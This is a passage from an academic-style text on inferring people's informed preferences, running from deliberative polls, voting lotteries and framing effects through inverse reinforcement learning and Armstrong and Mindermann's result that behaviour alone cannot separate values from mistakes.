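The Dallas surveys give this some support. They included two questions about which party controlled each chamber of Congress, which the discussions didn't cover. Participants answered these no better at the end of the weekend than at the beginning, but they had improved by the following July. The event may have started them on the longer process Althaus has in mind. By the time they knew more, though, their policy opinions had mostly returned to where they started, which fits poorly with the simulations. Two quiz questions are weak evidence, and ten months of following the news is not the same as twenty years.

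If only years of following politics can make someone informed, a short experiment can never test the simulation. We would have to go back to comparing people who chose to follow politics with people who did not, which brings back selection bias. It seems more sensible to treat the weekend and the simulation as estimates of different things. The weekend shows what people think after a short, intensive introduction to the issues, while the simulation is supposed to show what they would think if they had the knowledge of someone who regularly follows politics.

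The same dispute arises over López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, in which randomly selected citizens would take a course before an election and only they could vote. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks Althaus's objection applies to the lottery too. Brennan has a similar doubt, since most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after studying it for a semester.

López-Guerra, in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, replies that a voter needs to know only which policy is likely to work, not why it works or how to do the research. Parents can make a competent decision about a child's brain surgery by consulting several neurologists. Similarly, fifty randomly chosen economics professors could rate the candidates' economic claims, and voters could read the ratings. Only 2 per cent of a panel of economists agreed that the Republican tax reform of 2017 would promote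 growth, a result that a voter can understand in seconds.

This answers Brennan well, since he wants elections to have good outcomes. It works less well against Althaus, because a voter who has memorised the panel's rating is no better at interpreting next week's news. And the economists can only tell her whether a tax cut would raise growth. She might want the cut even if it wouldn't, because she thinks people should keep what they earn, and a day of arguing about that could change her vote more than the rating does.

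The lottery has an advantage over a simulation as a way of learning informed preferences. A random sample of the whole public, including uninformed people, takes the course and votes, so nobody has to infer what an uninformed woman would want from the votes of informed people who share her recorded characteristics. People who learn nothing from the course still vote. López-Guerra accepts this, arguing that a few badly informed members need not make the electorate choose worse.

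Chance still affects who is in the sample. With 500 voters and an evenly divided public, the result would fall, 95 times in 100, within about 4.4 percentage points of what the whole public would have chosen after the course. That is too imprecise to detect the three-point gap that Bartels estimated between real and informed presidential votes. To get within one point, the lottery would need about 9,600 voters. The organisers would also have to make sure the people selected turned up. López-Guerra leaves open whether to pay or compel them, but the differences between the two groups in America in One Room suggest that a purely voluntary course could attract an unusual electorate.

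Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, objects that whoever designs the course will have the opportunity and the motive to slant it. López-Guerra admits the danger but answers that politicians could slant a knowledge test just as easily. He is right, and his reply also applies to the test that a simulation relies on. Officials could make a slanted course easier to detect by recording each person's preferred candidate before and after it. A large shift towards the governing party would raise suspicion, although good evidence in that party's favour could produce the same shift.

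Most citizens would have no vote in any given election, and many people will find that unacceptable however accurate the result. López-Guerra compares the chosen voters to people whom a society picks at random to live as billionaires for a day, since their luck does not make them permanently superior to anyone. But unlike the billionaires, the chosen voters would be choosing a government for everyone else.

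### Voting correctly

A much less demanding approach is to keep a person's values as they are and check whether their vote served those values. *Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 1997) defines a correct vote as one for the candidate the voter would have chosen with full information about the candidates. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) defines correct voting as voting in accordance with one's own values and priorities.

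To compute the standard, the researchers find out what a voter cares about, such as party, policies, endorsements by groups the voter likes, and the incumbent's record. They score each candidate on how well they satisfy those concerns, and the candidate with the best score is the correct choice for that voter. In real elections, they take the candidates' positions from the perceptions of better-informed survey respondents, so as not to rely on the voter's own mistakes about those positions.

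In an invented example, Elena belongs to candidate A's party, wants lower taxes, and cares three times as much about school funding as about either of these. A agrees with her on taxes but would cut school funding. B belongs to the other party and takes the opposite position on both issues. If agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1, and schools count three times, then A scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and B scores −1 − 1 + 3 = +1, so Elena's correct vote is for B. She votes for A out of loyalty, without knowing about the planned cuts.

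An arithmetic standard like this might miss what Elena would decide, so Lau and Redlawsk checked it by experiment. Participants followed a mock presidential campaign on a computer, with invented candidates and more information than anyone had time to read, and then voted. Lau and Redlawsk then showed participants full information about the candidates and asked whether they would still vote the same way. Most said they would. Lau and Redlawsk could also predict people's own judgements about their correct vote reasonably well from the kind of data that ordinary election surveys collect.

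This goes further than most work on enlightened preferences, because the researchers compared a computed proxy with what people decided when they had the information. But the comparison may be biased, because someone who has just voted for a candidate may not want to admit a mistake and may read the additional facts as supporting that choice. If so, the check overestimates how often people vote correctly, and a proxy that agrees with their answers will be too close to their ordinary preferences. A researcher could measure this effect by giving a second group the full information before they vote, then comparing the two groups' final choices.

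Correct voting tests whether people know enough about the candidates and can combine what they know into a choice. It takes people's concerns as given, which was Bartels's objection to it. This makes the standard modest, but it also makes it much easier to believe that the result is Elena's own preference than that the informed vote the referendum model estimated for Doreen, the retired Conservative, is hers.

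### What pharmacists buy

To learn how informed people choose between products, researchers can often study shoppers who already have the relevant knowledge instead of teaching it to them. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro did this in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), using records of American households' purchases. A shop's own-brand headache remedy usually contains the same active ingredient as the national brand and costs less. The average shopper bought the national brand 26 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for pharmacists.

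The researchers also found that, for staples such as salt and sugar, the share of purchases that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people in other jobs. Across a much wider range of products, they concluded that mistakes and a lack of information explain a sizeable part of the premium people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller part of the premium for most food and drink. This pattern makes it less likely that chefs are simply stingy, since we would then expect them to avoid expensive brands of everything.

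Pharmacists are a real version of a proxy suggested earlier for the misinformed smoker: the choices of people much like him who know the facts. What would allow them to speak for everyone else? Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who are informed must choose as the others would choose if they were informed. In symbols, for people with characteristics *x*,

P(choice | informed, *x*) = P(choice if informed | uninformed, *x*).

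A researcher can observe what pharmacists buy, but not what other people would buy if they knew what pharmacists know. Pharmacists' shopping records therefore cannot confirm that the two are the same.

The simulation of an informed electorate depends on the same condition, which is much more plausible for aspirin. Nearly everyone who buys a headache remedy wants to get rid of the headache without paying more than necessary, and pharmacists know more about how to do that. Political experts don't share a single aim. A well-informed trade unionist and a well-informed landlord may agree about what a rent control law would do and still vote on opposite sides.

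The condition could fail even with headache remedies. A pharmacist who works for a chain may get a staff discount on its own brand, which would make knowledge seem to affect choices more than it does. An anxious customer who trusts a famous brand may also get more relief from it, because expectations affect how much pain people feel. If she learned what the pharmacist knows, she would save money but might lose some of that relief. The pharmacist's purchases don't show how the customer would weigh the savings against the relief.

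The pharmacist data therefore provide evidence about the effect of factual knowledge, together with whatever else comes with years of training and practice, but little about the effect of reflection. A pharmacist can know exactly what nicotine does and still smoke, and the shopping data would record her cigarette purchases as those of an informed consumer.

### People who ignore the display

In the canteen described earlier, a man took cake or fruit, whichever was at the front of the counter. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), suggest learning from the people around him who choose the same dish wherever it is placed. They use the word "frame" for anything that should not affect the choice, such as the position of the dishes.

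Suppose 70 per cent of diners take fruit when it is in front, and 40 per cent take it when the cake is in front. Assume also that nobody picks a dish because it is at the back. Then 40 per cent take fruit wherever it is, 30 per cent take cake wherever it is, and 30 per cent take whatever is in front. Among the 70 per cent who choose consistently, about 57 per cent (40/70) prefer fruit.

The estimate that 57 per cent prefer fruit is right for the whole canteen only if the 30 per cent who follow the display have the same mix of tastes as the people who ignore it. The true share could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if the followers would all choose cake without the display's influence, to 70 per cent, if they would all choose fruit. The estimate based on pharmacists depends on a similar condition, that informed people have the same mix of tastes as uninformed people. The canteen estimate also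 assumes that the followers have a preference to discover, which critics of preference purification deny.

Goldin and Reck propose ways to investigate how people's tastes relate to their consistency. One is to find something that makes people more consistent without changing what they like. For example, the canteen could give a random half of its diners a plain menu to read while they queue. Suppose that in this group 46 per cent take fruit and 34 per cent take cake regardless of the display. The menu has made another 10 per cent of diners consistent, and 60 per cent of them chose fruit. That is close to the original 57 per cent, which makes it more reasonable to apply the estimate to the 20 per cent who still follow the display. A menu that listed calories would not work, because it might change what people wanted as well as how carefully they chose.

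Goldin and Reck applied their methods to data on workplace pensions. Some employers enrol new workers automatically and let them opt out, while others wait for workers to sign up. Workers who would save under either arrangement, or refuse under either, reveal a consistent preference. The rest accept the default their employer has set. They may be busy, confused or indifferent, and busy people might need a pension more or less than their colleagues. An employer who chose the default to suit the consistent workers could therefore choose badly for those the default affects most.

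Consistency is evidence that a particular frame did not determine someone's choice, but it does not show that the person knew the facts or would endorse the choice on reflection. A shopper who always buys the famous aspirin, whichever shelf it is on, may do so because he wrongly thinks it is stronger. The regretful smoker buys cigarettes whether the shop displays them or hides them behind a shutter, so a study of shop displays would classify him as a consistent chooser who prefers to smoke.

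## Inferring utility from imperfect behaviour

A smoker's purchases alone don't show what he values, so inverse reinforcement learning combines his behaviour with a theory of how people turn values into actions. The method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a utility function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, use the example of a driver. The analyst describes the positions the car can be in, the actions open to the driver, such as steering and braking, and how each action changes the car's position. The analyst also needs a record of what the driver did in each position, and a planner, which is a model of how someone with given values would act, mistakes included. The output is a utility function or, more often, a probability for each of many candidates:

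P(U | record) ∝ P(U) × P(a₁ | s₁, U) × P(a₂ | s₂, U) × …

Here U is a candidate utility function, and P(U) is how plausible it seemed before anyone saw the record. The planner supplies the other terms, such as P(a₁ | s₁, U), the probability that someone with utility function U would take action a₁ in situation s₁. A candidate becomes more plausible when it makes the recorded actions likely. Many utility functions can fit the same record equally well, so P(U) may still affect the result however long the record is.

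Even recording someone's behaviour requires judgement about what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots in which somebody attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action like any other treats it as evidence of his values, though a reflex may reveal nothing about them.

### The noisy-choice rule

Assuming a planner that always picks the best option is too strict, because a single slip by the driver would give the true utility function a probability of zero. Most researchers therefore let the planner make random errors, and assume that errors that lose more value are rarer. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value), so the person chooses at random when β is 0 and picks the best option almost every time when β is large.

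With the invented numbers used earlier, smoking is worth 10 to the misinformed smoker while he thinks it is harmless, and would be worth −10 if he knew the risk. Not smoking is worth 0, so the probability that he smokes now is exp(10β) / (exp(10β) + 1).

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes, if he thinks it is harmless | 73% | 99.3% |
| Smokes, if he knows the risk | 27% | 0.7% |

This is called the Boltzmann rule, and there are respectable arguments for it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) collects several sets of axioms that lead to it. One axiom requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer, which is not always sensible. Suppose β is 0.1 and the shop puts a second, identical packet beside the first. Because the rule treats the identical packets as separate options, the predicted chance that the man buys cigarettes rises from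 73 to 84 per cent, although he has been offered nothing new.

The same work points out that choices reveal only β multiplied by the scale of the utilities. A more careful chooser with β = 0.5 who values smoking at 10 behaves exactly like a less careful one with β = 0.05 who values it at 100. An analyst who wants to compare how much the smoker and somebody else care has to fix the scale by assumption.

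### Why noise cannot stand in for a false belief

Suppose the analyst uses the noisy rule with β = 0.1, assumes that the smoker knows the risk, and compares two candidate utility functions. Under the first, the smoker doesn't mind illness, so smoking is worth 10. Under the second, which is the true one, illness is worth −200 and smoking is worth −10. Each purchase is e times as likely under the first candidate as under the second (73 per cent against 27). If the analyst starts with even odds, five purchases make the false candidate about 148 times as probable as the true one, and further purchases make the analyst more confident in the false candidate.

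Adjusting β doesn't help, because noise can raise the chance of choosing a worse option towards one half but never above it. This man smokes nearly every day, so he errs consistently in one direction. The model can then explain his behaviour only by changing the values it attributes to him, and a helper built on the result would have no reason to mention asbestos in a flat he was about to rent.

The remedy is to infer the smoker's belief about the risk as well. A third candidate explanation is then that he dreads illness but thinks smoking is harmless. This fits his purchases exactly as well as the first, so the analyst is now undecided instead of confidently wrong, which is an improvement. Other behaviour can help the analyst choose between them. If the smoker wears a seat belt and avoids asbestos, he probably does mind being ill.

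### The doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a planner that models both false beliefs and temptation. For temptation they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. Someone who discounts this way may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch to preferring the 100 dollars.

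In their main example, Alice walks through a small town with two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. She takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. Neither a simple preference for doughnuts nor one for the café explains her choice, since the first branch was closer and she stopped before reaching the café.

An example with invented numbers shows how temptation explains her route. A doughnut gives her 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, so it is worth 2 in total. The café gives her 5 on arrival and 5 one step later, so it is worth 10. In this example, k is 1.

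| | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the second shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop (3 steps from the start) | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | |
| Second doughnut shop (4 steps) | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 10 − 8/2 = 6.00 |
| Café (6 steps) | 5/7 + 5/8 = 1.34 | 5/3 + 5/4 = 2.92 |

At the start the café looks best to Alice, so she sets off for it. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut looks best because its pleasure is immediate and its downside is still a step away. Economists would call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that the short route will end in a doughnut, worth only 0.67 to her now. Reaching the café by an eight-step detour that avoids both shops is worth 5/9 + 5/10 = 1.06, so she takes the detour.

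Evans and colleagues worked backwards from the routes, using a computer to compare many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise that could explain them. Two explanations fit Alice's route. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may also have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

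In another test, the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the café visit involved a detour that makes little sense for someone who prefers doughnuts.

### Checking the model against people

The walkers were cartoon figures who could not be asked what they really wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, people wrote their own explanations without knowing how much the walker knew. The model's top three kinds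 of explanation for each route matched the participants', and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

The third experiment used the three trips with two doughnuts and one café visit. Of 50 participants, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, and Evans and colleagues compared this with the model's 0.59. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the margin of error was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split, and because the share of people who give an answer is not the same as a degree of confidence in it. The result does count against the simple rule that people value most whatever they choose most, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts.

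Agreement with onlookers also can't show that the inference is right, because the model and the onlookers may share the same folk theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues themselves say that the field needs another standard. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) used a better one, because the researchers chose each character's goal and so knew the right answer. In one puzzle, a character who wants a red gem behind two locked doors spends a key on the first door before collecting enough keys for the second, and gets stuck. Participants recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened. Inference with a Boltzmann planner, which treats the character as having thought the whole maze through, shifted probability towards a yellow gem, the only one still within reach. Inference with a planner that looks only a few steps ahead before acting gave answers much like the participants'.

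In a second game, where characters spelled words with blocks, the Boltzmann planner handled short-sighted plans well, probably because the characters corrected these mistakes within a move or two. Noise seems an adequate model of mistakes that people soon correct, but it does badly with errors that they act on to the end, such as the smoker's false belief.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

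Engineers normally judge a model by how well it predicts. Steinhardt and Evans warn that this can select the wrong utility function. In their simplest example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the goal right, but wrongly predicts a day off every three weeks, is less accurate. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first model wrongly predicts that the person will ignore it.

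They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. A standard planning model with random noise predicts that anyone who cares about the paper will write it at once. After six idle days, inference with this model gave a very high probability that she didn't care about it. When she wrote it, the estimate returned to roughly where it began, since the only explanation left was that she acted more or less at random. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

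Real behaviour may contain enough other clues that the right theory predicts better in the end. For example, a student who enjoys studying will read widely, while one who wants to pass will read what is on the exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but doubt that the right theory always predicts better. In language modelling, systems that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than systems that represented its grammar, even though sentences do have grammar.

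In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard planners before the inferred utility function goes wrong. They later found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that even a very mild error in the planner can produce a very large error in the inferred utilities.

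A small error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred utility. Suppose a tired man picks up the bleach instead of the lemonade one time in a hundred, and we apply the noisy rule to his choices with β = 1. Odds of 99 to 1 imply that lemonade is better than bleach by ln 99, or about 4.6. The rule gives the same answer whether he thinks bleach is slightly nasty or would give everything he owns to avoid drinking it. The planner is wrong about one choice in a hundred, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Skalse and Abate's result shows that such large errors can happen, not that they usually do. An analyst could fix the problem here by allowing for slips that have nothing to do with value, but would have to think of slips first. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of human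 behaviour will ever be free of such modelling errors.

More varied data would help with the boring task, because the short cut exposes the mistake. It may not help with Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does across a wide range of imaginary situations. Steinhardt and Evans think the theory may still be false, and that people who doubt it rely on their experience of addiction, which nobody has managed to state as a formal assumption. An alternative they mention is to predict the choices people make after thinking hard, taking advice or trying things out, and to treat those choices as the guide to their values. Prediction would then be the right goal, but the analyst would need records of people reflecting, and most records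 are of everyday choices such as purchases.

### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear as people learn what they like. For example, a man who joins a film service may watch horror and comedies for a month before he finds out that he likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about someone like this from seeing his choices but not how much he enjoyed them.

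Whether a person's utility can be inferred from their choices depends on how they learn. Regret here means the total enjoyment someone has missed by not picking the best option from the start. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. The other type studied is a noisy chooser who follows the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of the options approach the truth. In the table, "guaranteed" means that a method exists whose average error also shrinks to zero, and "impossible" means that every method fails on at least one learner.

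| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Noisy chooser with improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a noisy chooser with the true utilities would pick each option | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The utility of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed, with conditions |

To prove the impossibility, suppose the man watches only thrillers from the first night. He has no regret if he loves thrillers and finds everything else worthless, but he also has no regret if he likes all films equally. However long we observe him, we can't tell the two cases apart, and they call for quite different advice once no thrillers are left.

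A noisy chooser reveals more about his preferences. He sometimes watches a comedy and seldom watches horror, and these frequencies show how he ranks the films he likes less. To recover his utilities, the observer must know his β, fix a zero point (since adding the same amount to every utility changes none of his choices), and wait until the chooser has tried every option at least once. If the observer can recover all the utilities, he can also identify the best option, so the conjectures would add only better bounds, which don't get worse when the chooser picks some options very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the noisy chooser is an unrealistic model of limited human reasoning, because he would have to estimate the value of each option perfectly before choosing imperfectly among them.

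Awkwardly, the observer achieves the guarantee for the best option by copying the person's ordinary preference, assuming that their favourite is whatever they chose last time in the same situation. This works because, by assumption, experience gradually turns that preference into an informed one. A man who picks a film finds out within two hours whether he was right, but the misinformed smoker may not find out for thirty years, and an observer who copied his last choice would keep buying cigarettes during that time.

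The proofs also assume that the true utilities stay fixed while the person discovers them. This assumption fits films better than it fits Nadia's case, since her winter in the cabin gave her a taste for solitude that she did not have before. Her behaviour would look the same whether she had discovered that taste or acquired it.

### Limited attention and foresight

Recent work has added other human limits to the planner. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modelled drivers who notice only some of what is on the road. A driver from southern California, for example, may have learned to ignore ice. They simulated such a driver and then tried to explain the routes with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that drivers see everything. The best fit was poor, even with a bonus for driving on ice added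 to the utility function and with noise and impatience fitted to the data. A driver simulated from this fit wandered more than the original, sometimes missed the destination, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often.

This result is stronger than the smoker's case, where a wrong utility function could at least reproduce the behaviour. None of the utility functions that Banerjee and colleagues tried could do so, which would have given a careful analyst some warning. When they used the right kind of planner, they recovered most of the drivers' biases, including in scenes taken from real traffic, where twelve minutes of driving per driver was enough. But all the drivers were simulated, and the researchers supplied the true utility function in advance and inferred only the biases.

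*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers both preferences and planning limits from how language models play games about shared resources. A player that contributes little to a common fund may care little about the other player, look only one round ahead, or give little weight to later rounds. The paper's planner allows for all three, along with noise, a habit of repeating the last move, and occasional random slips. This planner predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning, and a version fitted to one game was still somewhat useful in the others. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tasks did not consistently predict play.

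Language models have one advantage over people as subjects, because Abels and colleagues had told each model what to care about. The inferred priorities broadly matched these instructions, though the weights varied between models and games. This is closer to a real check than agreement with onlookers. It is still an easy case, because the researchers also told the players exactly how their partner would behave, which left little chance for false beliefs.

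Other work models how far ahead people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets planning depth vary with the situation, and cites a large study of route choice in which a planner that looked ten steps ahead predicted people's routes at least as well as one with no limit. But as the example of the man with the boring task shows, a model can predict behaviour better without having the right values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about their utilities to work out what it would be best for them to do. Evans and colleagues got definite answers about Alice partly because they considered only a few possible tastes and a very small town.

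### Which corrections the methods supply

An analyst who has separate estimates of a person's beliefs, planning and utilities can correct one and leave the others alone. For the misinformed smoker, the analyst replaces his false belief with the true risk and predicts that he would stop. This is an informed preference in the strict sense, and it is the smoker's own, whereas the informed votes in the simulated referendum were inferred from other people. The prediction depends on the estimates being right, and it would be wrong if the smoker doesn't actually mind illness.

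Planning can be corrected in a similar way. With k set to zero, Alice compares 10 with 2 and walks on to the café. But setting k to zero treats her impatience as a mistake, and her behaviour doesn't show that it is one. Beth takes a detour to avoid her craving, which is fair evidence that she disowns it, but Alice has done nothing similar. She may regret the doughnut, or she may like giving in now and then. An analyst who overrules her makes the same sort of judgement as the economist who declared that the man in the canteen really wanted fruit.

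None of these methods accounts for reconsidered values, because they all hold the utility function fixed while the analyst corrects everything else. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing values as people talk about them, since it infers how much weight an agent gives to each of several named values. But people choose the names beforehand, and the weights describe how the agent behaves now, in simulated firefighting and route planning.

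A utility function inferred from behaviour does not show which of a person's desires should overrule the others. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who hates Steve but wishes he hated nobody. If Fred's behaviour reveals his hatred, the inferred function will assign positive value to harming Steve. If Fred has ever acted on his wish to be a better man, the function may include that wish too, but only as another preference to be weighed against the hatred. If the hatred has more weight, correcting Fred's beliefs and improving his planning will produce a better plan for killing Steve.

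## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thinks researchers have made very little headway on inferring what a person wants, even in an easy version of the problem. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an analyst has unlimited computing power and a lookup table showing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The analyst only has to produce a rough account, in any sensible form, of what the person wants. For Fred, that would still mean working out which of his desires are his values and which are lapses.

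One row of the table shows what the misinformed smoker would do after reading a plain summary of the medical evidence. If he would stop smoking, the analyst has learned something close to his informed preference without inferring any values. But another row shows what he would do after looking at photographs of diseased lungs for an hour, and a third shows what he would do after meeting a cheerful smoker of ninety-five. Everything he learns in all three cases may be true, and the table does not indicate which row shows what he really wants. The regretful smoker already knows the risks, so he would probably still smoke in most rows.

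A helper that copied the table would imitate the smoker perfectly, so it would keep buying cigarettes. To do better than he does, it needs a model of his mistakes that shows which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Existing models are crude and mostly assume that people choose well apart from random noise. Christiano thinks this is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

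Predictive accuracy cannot guide the training of such a model, because it does not show which part of a decision was good. Christiano accepts that cognitive science might eventually supply an answer, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined. The best bet for a principled account of what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what the smoker asked for help with.

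### Three accounts of one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. It uses three terms:

- A **policy**, π, is a complete list of what a person does in every situation, like Christiano's table.
- A **reward function**, R, is the reinforcement-learning name for a utility function. Here it gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1.
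- A **planner**, p, as before, turns values into actions, mistakes included. Here it takes a reward function and produces a policy.

A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, meaning the planner, given those values, produces exactly what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the analyst knows π perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

Take a man who smokes whenever he can. At least three pairs fit him.

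| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | What he does | How to serve his values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes | Fetch cigarettes |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes | Hide them |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes | Anything will do |

The same construction works for more complicated behaviour. If he smokes at work but never near his daughter, the analyst can assign a reward of 1 to what he does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A rational planner then reproduces his policy. If the analyst reverses both the planner and the sign of every reward, the result is a perverse person who behaves identically. The indifferent planner has the policy written into it.

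The theorem's one-line proof also uses the indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the rewards are. Any reward function paired with this planner fits the behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no values. A companion result is that, for any planner capable of producing the person's behaviour, some reward function makes it do so. An analyst who assumes the wrong planner may therefore find values that fit perfectly and get no warning of the error.

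Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Behaviour does not determine the zero point or scale of the rewards, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. A single setting may also reveal too little about someone's values, but the analyst can resolve this by observing a perfectly rational person in more settings. More settings do not resolve the ambiguity described by the theorem. Suppose cigarettes go up to £50 a packet and the man stops buying them. On the perverse account, he would love to spend £50 on cigarettes but fails to. This is absurd, but it fits every purchase he makes or would make.

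### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the rewards turns a program for any pair that fits him into a program for his policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair that fits him can have a program shorter than 999,900 bits. The rational, perverse and indifferent pairs in the table need only the policy's program and a few more instructions, perhaps another 100 bits. Each is therefore within about 200 bits of the shortest possible, whether or not it describes the smoker correctly.

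A reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of the man's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias called anchoring. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

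Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's policy, meaning what they would do in each situation, does not determine which of their actions reflect their values and which are mistakes. Two analysts with the same record of behaviour could therefore reach different conclusions about the person's values, because each has to add assumptions and people's assumptions differ. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle involving gambles, the respondents disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

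A good objection to this part of the argument is that the reasonable pair's complexity does not by itself show that Occam's razor fails, because the policy is complicated too. If the man's behaviour really comes from values and planning, the shortest program for his policy may work by representing both. The three artificial pairs would then contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. The argument also seems to prove too much, since physicists still rely on simplicity even though someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that exactly this history must happen.

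Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and the objection justifies their caution. But the comparison with physics is imperfect, because physicists want to predict what happens, and here every pair makes the same predictions. The brain may also not divide neatly into values and a planner, in which case its shortest description would not contain the pair we want. Even if the objection succeeds, reversing the planner and the rewards takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity would barely separate the man's values from their exact opposite. The size of the gap would also depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed standard for choosing one.

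Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three artificial pairs, but would allow a mixture in which the man is indifferent on weekdays and rational at weekends.

Perverse and indifferent planners are easy to rule out by assumption, but less extreme accounts would remain. One is that the man is rational about everything except tobacco, which many doctors believe about their patients. Other people believe that he is rational about tobacco too and simply likes it. The table would show whether he would take a pill that removed his craving, but somebody would still have to decide whether taking the pill or smoking reveals his values. The theorem matters most in disputes like this,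 where sensible people hold both views and even a complete record of behaviour would not settle the matter.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People make such decisions about one another every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions: regret* defines these as assumptions that favour one pair over another when both produce the same policy. Since no observation can confirm such an assumption, he treats it as part of the definition of a person's values rather than a means of discovering them.

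*Anchoring vs Taste: a model* gives an example. A man spins a wheel that shows either £0.01 or £100, and offers £1 for a bar of chocolate after the low number or £3 after the high one. On another occasion he watches a film in which someone bites into the same bar. He offers £3 if the film shows that it contains nuts, and £1 if it doesn't. The prices are the same in both cases, but we would say that the wheel biased him in the first case and that he likes nuts in the second.

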